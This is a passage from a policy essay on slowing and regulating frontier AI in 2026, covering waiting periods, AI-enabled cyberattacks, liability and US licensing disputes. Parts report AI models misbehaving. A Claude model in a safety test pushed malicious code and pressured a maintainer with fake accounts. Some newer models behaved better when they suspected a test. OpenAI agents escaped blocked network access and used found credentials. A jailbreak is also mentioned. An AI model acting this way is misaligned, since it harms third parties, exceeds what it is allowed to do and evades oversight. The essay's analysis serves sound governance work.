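| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for most white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| At most 15 percent of computing power for making AI more capable | About a year |

These are medians from very uncertain models, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The first is so short because research continues while the training run is on hold. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost indescribably inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and only slowing down.

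None of the measures in the table gives a legislature enough time to see a harm and pass a law against it, if the law takes as long as the AI Act did. Pacing would help mainly if governments had already drafted rules and trained inspectors, or if safety researchers used the extra months well. Larsen and Dean say even a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system.

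Any limit also has to be enforceable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should first report how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check. Otherwise a company could obey a waiting period on the chips that inspectors can see and break it on the others. Disclosure seems the most useful place to start, because little is lost if the slow forecasts turn out to be right.

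OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to push it below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that companies could game the limit. For instance, a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was.

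Critics also distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the November plan, which suggests that investors didn't expect much sacrifice.

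The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at only four to eight months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this is the wrong measure, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, and computing power matters more as AI does more of the research. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Amodei nevertheless rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and he wants a pause to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

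## The size, reversibility and traceability of harm from AI

Extra time is most useful when a harm is hard to undo. Irreversibility is one of the five criteria in Thierer's "anti-catastrophe principle", his exception to permissionless innovation. Whether AI meets the five criteria depends on which of its harms is being considered.

| Criterion | Everyday harms, such as false statements and biased decisions | Misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons | Loss of control over AI systems |
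|---|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Yes | Yes for cyberattacks, disputed for mass killing | Disputed |
| Tangible | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Immediate | Yes | Yes for cyberattacks, disputed for mass killing | Disputed |
| Irreversible | Seldom | Often | Probably |
| Catastrophic | Seldom | Possibly | Yes |

The criteria work well for most everyday harms. Chatbots will keep making false statements about real people, but a court can order a correction and compensation, so governments have little reason to require approval before anyone releases a chatbot.

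Tangibility is the most doubtful of the five. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that generative AI is a continuation of search engines and social media rather than a revolution. On this view, its typical harms are to public debate. A few companies control what people read, and a chatbot that adapts to each user may tell everyone what they already believe. Such harms are hard to measure, so Thierer has some reason to leave them out of his exception. But a harm that reaches nearly everybody is hard to measure partly because it leaves no comparison group, as was also the case with leaded petrol. Abiri thinks governments were wrong to leave search engines and social media unregulated for decades, and doesn't want them to repeat the mistake.

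Cyberattacks can contribute to physical harm, though they too can look intangible because thieves often take only data. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals delayed a patient's results, and the hospital trust later listed the delay among the factors that contributed to the patient's death.

Hardly anybody denies that an engineered pandemic, or the loss of control over very capable AI systems, would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. People disagree mainly about how likely these disasters are and how soon they could happen.

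### One model, many copies

Copies of an AI model tend to respond to the same problem in the same way, whereas two doctors seldom make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose 1,000 hospitals buy diagnostic software, and each product has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every hospital buys a different product, about ten will have a flawed one, and almost never more than 30. If they all buy the same product, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 have the flaw and a 99 percent chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but an insurer would need more than thirty times the reserves to cover the hospitals that share a product.

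The same is true of misuse. A trick that gets round the safeguards on one copy of a model will usually work on the others, and a criminal with one working AI agent can run a hundred copies of it.

Ordinary software can already cause widespread harm that withdrawing it does not undo. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

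Shared models also have an advantage, because one repair can fix every copy. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Some of the company's testers had felt before the release that something was off. Trial and error worked about as well as its defenders could hope in this case, where the harm was mild and visible to users and one company controlled the model.

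### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The best evidence on misuse comes from autumn 2026, when attackers began using AI agents on a large scale. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explains that an operator sets a goal and the software divides it into steps, carries them out and uses the results to choose what to do next, often against many targets at once. In the campaigns investigators have documented, people still picked the targets and oversaw the attacks.

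Three governments reported the rise in different ways:

- **Britain:** The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.
- **Japan:** The data protection regulator received fewer than 200 reports of breaches a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026)).
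- **United States:** The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October, against targets that included government and law enforcement.

Only Japan published figures. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold in October. Four of the six largest leaks since April also came in those 16 days. Attacks may have risen less than reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can cause many of its customers to report breaches. The figures also don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't, though Nippon.com attributes many of the breaches to AI.

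American officials have published less. The country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it has responded to "numerous" incidents but gives no count and doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. Companies have been more specific. Microsoft reported that AI agents working for a Chinese state-aligned group tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike described another China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them.

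The NCSC's diagnosis supports the case for light regulation. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new, the tools were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. On this evidence, a country could protect itself better by getting companies to install updates and remove forgotten passwords than by licensing AI models.

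But organisations have known about these practices for years and many still don't follow them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. An AI agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password that could once have sat unnoticed on a company's server for years. So preventable harm may still happen on a large scale. An NCSC official also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

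The diagnosis also describes attacks that used cheap, widely available models. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring assessment, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test had no planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, and October's good practice may not be enough once criminals have models that capable.

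### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, gives up that ability. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep, copy and change them.

ARTEX, the most popular attack tool of the autumn, shows how little a withdrawal can achieve. The program uses a language model to test computer systems for weaknesses. Its developer published it in July 2026, apparently for legitimate security testing, and removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that between June and late November, researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels that users had left visible on the internet. Of these, 90 percent first appeared after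 the withdrawal. Someone published an English translation of the tool on the same day the developer removed the original.

Many of those panels belong to security researchers, and some were counted twice because they changed address. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found only 1,465 machines running the tool in early November, but this was a snapshot rather than a running total. Withdrawing ARTEX didn't stop its spread, but the tool was getting a lot of publicity and might have spread faster if the developer had left it up.

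A developer can't recall a published model, so it has to make the model safe before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model, by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

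The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general software skills. A model that can find and fix bugs in ordinary programs can also find the ones an attacker could exploit, even if its training data included little about attacks. Filtering may work better where the danger comes from specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, and the filtering hardly reduced their general ability. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

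Open weights have large benefits. Researchers can examine the models, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to an outside company, and people in poorer countries can adapt them cheaply. The NCSC expects capable open-source models to make it easier to build specialised tools for both defence and attack. Open-weight models also tend to lag some months behind the best closed ones, so governments can often see a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appears in an open one.

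That lag would allow time for testing. Publishing weights is about as close as the software industry comes to the irreversible adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and waiting a few months to publish gives up much less of the benefit than never publishing. The case for requiring a safety test is therefore stronger before a company publishes the weights of a frontier model than before it updates a chatbot. If developers in other countries ignored the requirement, however, users everywhere could download their models.

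### Who would pay

Shavell showed that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful enough only if victims can sue successfully and the companies can pay. AI makes both conditions harder to meet.

An injured person has to prove what caused the harm. The developer of a neural network often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and an outsider has much less information. Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives a patient bad advice, local law probably applies to the company, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal, never took his case to court, and Tran notes that it would have raised difficult questions about which country's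 law applied.

Criminals are even harder to reach. ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine. The FBI announced no arrests and named no suspects when it issued its December warning (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Victims can more easily identify the company that lost their data. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax failed to install a security patch for more than two months, and thieves took the records of about 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, or less than $5 a person.

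Lawyers have proposed several repairs.

Under **strict liability**, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the AI system caused the harm, so some proposals shift that burden too. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and let a court presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The EU never adopted a companion law specifically for AI. Strict liability could discourage developers from publishing open models, since they would be liable for uses they can't monitor.

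Compulsory insurance helps when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Tran reports that large insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. But in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon explained that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

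Tran looks to nuclear power for a solution. Under the international conventions, a reactor's operator is strictly liable whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. Governments often cover part of the damage above a limit. In the United States, every reactor owner must also contribute after a serious accident at any reactor, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier AI companies would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. But Tran doubts that taxpayers should underwrite AI companies whose products may not benefit the public in the way vaccines do. Tran also thinks rivalry between countries will make an international scheme hard to agree on.

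Punitive damages could deter companies from risking disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts should also charge it for the larger disaster of the same kind that it risked. Suppose a company's carelessness creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion and a 1-in-10 chance of a related accident costing $10 million. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the company's expected penalty is also $1 billion, even if the disaster never happens.

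Weil's proposal is an ingenious answer to the objection that nobody can sue after a catastrophe, but it depends on a smaller accident coming first and on courts estimating a risk that experts can't agree on. The punitive award in the example is 1,000 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten times or more will rarely be constitutional, so legislators would probably have to authorise it. Few companies could pay $10 billion, so Weil combines the proposal with compulsory insurance.

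### AI systems that act on their own

All these remedies assume that some person or company decided what the AI system would do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

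When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance doesn't explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model takes the situation to be real.

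Defenders of trial and error can fairly say that this accident was small and produced a useful warning. Investigators studied it, published the results and found that later models did better. The test also lacked safeguards that ordinary customers can't switch off.

The institute, a professional safety body, still lost track of what its test was doing to a stranger. It could reconstruct events because it had run the model itself. If an anonymous operator had run an open-weight model instead, the maintainer would have had far less evidence.

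The incident also falls well short of a loss of control over AI, in which a system would keep going while competent people tried to stop it, perhaps by copying itself to other machines or hiding what it was doing. The July incident, like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, is better evidence that models will sometimes do harmful things in pursuit of a task than that they could get away with it for long, though that ability should grow as they become better hackers. If models learn to behave well whenever they suspect a test, the smaller accidents that trial and error relies on may become rarer without the danger shrinking.

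### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, differ enormously.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38 percent (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3 percent (median) |
| 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5 to 10 percent (medians, depending on the wording) |
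| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, in 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10 percent |

Hubinger gave this as a personal estimate and judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well and that they are learning to cheat the scoring.

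Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI takeover are too unreliable to guide policy. These estimates rest on personal judgement, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory of how an AI system would take over. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to go into AI safety, which biases the estimates of those who know most about the subject.

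Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also asked American college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5 percent. When the institute asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. AI researchers have thought about the question more than most graduates, but few have any practice estimating small probabilities.

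Superforecasters do have such practice, and their low figure is the best evidence for the sceptical side. But they did badly at forecasting AI. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't show that the pessimists are right about extinction, because the institute found no relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term worry.

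Nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe is highly probable, or that it is so improbable that governments can ignore it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, accept that most experts who give warnings don't claim a high probability. They argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life still give states a duty under international law to regulate, because the risk is generally agreed to be above zero. That threshold is too low, because almost any risk is above zero, including the risk that a rule against AI will leave people without a cure they would otherwise have had.

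### Must the harm be probable and immediate?

Governments normally act to prevent disasters before they become highly probable. Aviation regulators require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If they acted only against probable crashes, they would almost never act. Requiring high probability before regulating is reasonable when the harm is modest, because a rule against an unlikely small harm usually costs more than it saves, but it makes little sense when the harm is extreme.

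A rough calculation shows that even a low probability of extinction can justify a safety rule. Suppose a rule delays the benefits of AI by a year, and a million people die because new medicines arrive later. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the rule saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,200. That is about a thirtieth of the risk if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, and about a four-hundredth if the risk is 5 percent. If the true risk were one in a million, no rule that led to a million deaths could be worthwhile. The calculation counts only people alive now, and including future generations would strengthen the case for the rule.

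Even the sceptical estimate in the table therefore justifies a costly rule if the rule works, but it may not work. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by taking steps that create catastrophic risks of their own. A licensing law might push development to countries with worse safety practices, or delay AI systems that could detect the next pandemic. A rule that raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,200 would do as much harm as the rule in the example does good. This objection is better than the demand for high probability, because people can investigate whether a particular rule would create such risks.

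There is a stronger case for requiring that harm be immediate, because a distant danger leaves time to learn. But whether a danger is distant enough depends on how long the response will take. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and the EU needed more than three years to pass its AI Act. For loss of control, it depends on how long researchers will need to make AI systems reliably controllable, which nobody knows. If they need ten years and sufficiently capable systems arrive in five, a government that waits until the danger is immediate will act too late. If such systems are 25 years away, the government can start with research and reporting requirements and leave stricter rules until it knows more.

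## Results of the rules and voluntary commitments applied to AI

Governments and companies have tried several kinds of control on AI, ranging from rules close to prior approval to promises that nobody enforces. Most are less than three years old and hardly any were tested against a comparison group, so there is much better evidence of how they work in practice than of whether they prevent harm.

### The American dispute of 2026

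In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed the American government. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process under which companies would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

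The draft order was much weaker than that. Görgen (2026) explains in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that companies could have chosen to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, after phone calls with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks. He said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

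Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It limits the access period to 30 days. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under a separate clause, the revised version creates no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licence without a new or existing law to authorise it.

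Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from two versions of a new model that Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everybody.

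The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the withdrawal denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but by its account the government had offered only verbal evidence when it acted.

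On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more of programmers’ harmless requests.

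The intervention therefore made one product slightly harder to misuse, but customers around the world lost access for almost three weeks. It did nothing about the other danger Mythos 5 turned out to pose. The model attacked a real software project during a British government test in July, even though nobody had jailbroken it.

For its next launch, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes the company as saying it did not want this process to "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

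### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, which published his fuller version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step amounts to a licence, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reaches the same conclusion, which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order.

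The administration's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI," as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Krishnan is right so far about the law, since a company may release an AI model without asking permission and a drug maker may not release a drug that way. But companies can accept strict limits without a legal order, as American comic-book publishers did when they adopted a strict code in 1954. Anthropic was forced to withdraw Fable, and Bove cites a report that it had earlier resisted requests to do so voluntarily. One forced withdrawal and one delayed launch are limited evidence of a permission system, though the largest companies have good reason to act as if one exists.

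The best criticism of the arrangement comes from opponents of drug-style approval. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse…*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such approval deeply flawed but thinks the informal version may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds about specific risks, and a company can challenge its decision. Under the informal version, nobody outside the government knows why Fable was judged too dangerous to sell or why it was later judged safe. A company cannot appeal, and the president can use the same informal powers to punish a company he dislikes.

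That last worry is plausible. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nobody has shown that the export controls were retaliation, but the government can't easily rule it out without publishing its reasons.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November it declined to hand over key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have a good reason to hide the hacking tests, since developers could train their models to do badly on them. Their reason for hiding which models the framework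 covers is much less clear.

Secrecy also favours large companies, because newcomers can't comply with rules they haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big developers have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

### Could AI models go through something like drug approval?

A drug application describes a fixed product with a defined use and reports trials with a measurable endpoint. A general-purpose AI model has only rough equivalents of these features.

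| In a drug application | Nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An endpoint, such as survival after five years | A score on a test of dangerous abilities | Nobody has established how much harm a given score implies |
| A fixed product | The model's trained weights | Further training, new tools and clever prompts all change what the model does |
| A defined use, such as lowering blood pressure | A list of permitted uses | Users can ask for almost anything |

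Measurable outcomes are easiest to find in cybersecurity. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't, so officials can test for this more objectively than for whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The article recommends keeping the order's tests but making the review compulsory, because a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind.

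The dispute over Fable suggests that an objective test is only half of an endpoint. Anthropic didn't deny that the model had found the flaws. It denied that this mattered, since other models could do the same and defenders do such work every day. A regulator would have to measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
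- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

This is a sensible start, although a company that wants to sell its models shouldn't be the one to set the passing score.

Researchers can also run randomized trials. In early 2024, OpenAI asked 100 biology experts and students to plan the steps of making a biological threat, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Such trials measure people's ability to cause harm without harming anyone, but they are slow, and each result applies only to the model tested.

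Tests before release can miss problems that appear only in long use. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this limited use revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access and used the failures to design better tests. A regulator could require a similar stage before public release, much as drug makers try a medicine on a few volunteers before running large trials. Such a stage would be useful only for dangers that a small group of cooperative users can trigger.

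The FDA already approves AI for well-defined uses. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, mostly for reading scans. In December 2024 it explained how makers could get certain software changes approved in advance, which partly solves the problem of a product that keeps changing. Branden Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that companies had recalled 60 of 950 such devices at least once, and that over 40 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The FDA had authorised most of the devices without a clinical trial because they resembled older ones. The comparison with drugs therefore works much better for AI products that do one job than for a model that writes poems, software and legal advice.

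### The case for certification and the case against it

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based mainly on the regulation of aircraft rather than drugs. A company would need permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power. While the model trained, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get a card stating the conditions under which people may use it.

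Requiring approval for frontier models would be easier than it sounds, because very few companies can afford to train them and they all do it in roughly the same way. Approval before training would also address the risk that somebody steals the model or the company misuses it internally, which approval before sale does not. The main gaps *Certified Safe* identifies are a list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release and reliable experiments to demonstrate that each requirement is met. Without these, an approval system would add expense without showing that a model is ready.

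The aviation evidence in *Certified Safe* is also weaker than it looks. The paper cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. American officials had certified the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and had not understood how new flight software could push the nose down. AI regulators would also be tempted to rely on the company, because its engineers understand the product best.

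Opponents make three main arguments, the first of which is that rules cause delay. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, makes the familiar point that officials get blamed for harmful approvals but not for slow ones, and gives drones as an example. American rules still generally require operators to keep their drones in sight, and a 2025 proposal to relax this had not taken effect by October 2026. Chisholm would rely on existing law, citing a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible in 2024 when its chatbot invented a refund policy. The customer got about 800 Canadian dollars, so the case supports relying on existing law for everyday harms but provides little evidence about large ones.

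A second concern is regulatory capture. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute warns that licensing could end up shielding established companies from competition. Rogers's study of medical devices supports this, since many more new firms entered the market when approval became easier. A threshold that covers only the largest training runs would reduce the problem, but it would not protect a small company that adapts a large company's model unless the law specified which of the two needed the certificate.

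The third argument concerns foreign competition. RANE thinks that the administration's restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The AI Futures Project gives a lead of four to eight months, and a 30-day review is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research while it waits. A short review is more certain to reduce sales than to reduce the lead. A rule that stopped training until officials approved it, as in *Certified Safe*, could delay the research as well.

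### OpenAI's pauses

The main alternative to approval in 2026 was for companies to restrain themselves. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice.

OpenAI announced the first pause, of two weeks, on 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the monitoring system it introduced in response (Fortune, 2026), automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

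The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance of a model learning to hide its intentions.

The second pause began on 20 September, barely a month after the first was announced. Experimental models had used a weakness in the internet's address system to reach outside services that OpenAI thought it had blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company was also reviewing several incidents from the summer, described in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one, agents found developers' access keys for Department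 of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

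These pauses are some of the best evidence that trial and error can work inside an AI company. Staff noticed a problem while it was small, stopped, and changed the system. The second breach shows that the first fixes were incomplete, and OpenAI expects to have to pause again. Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, which decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

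A pause of a few weeks at one company does little to slow the industry. Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's August pause, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had prompted it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that "neither is stopping". The heads of both companies have asked for a general slowdown, which suggests that they think restraint by one company isn't enough. In September Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

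Promises about the future have a weaker record than these pauses. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the safety commitments they had made to the Biden White House. The companies averaged 53 percent overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft. The researchers used public evidence, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI was revising its main safety document in August, and *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

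### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

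The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

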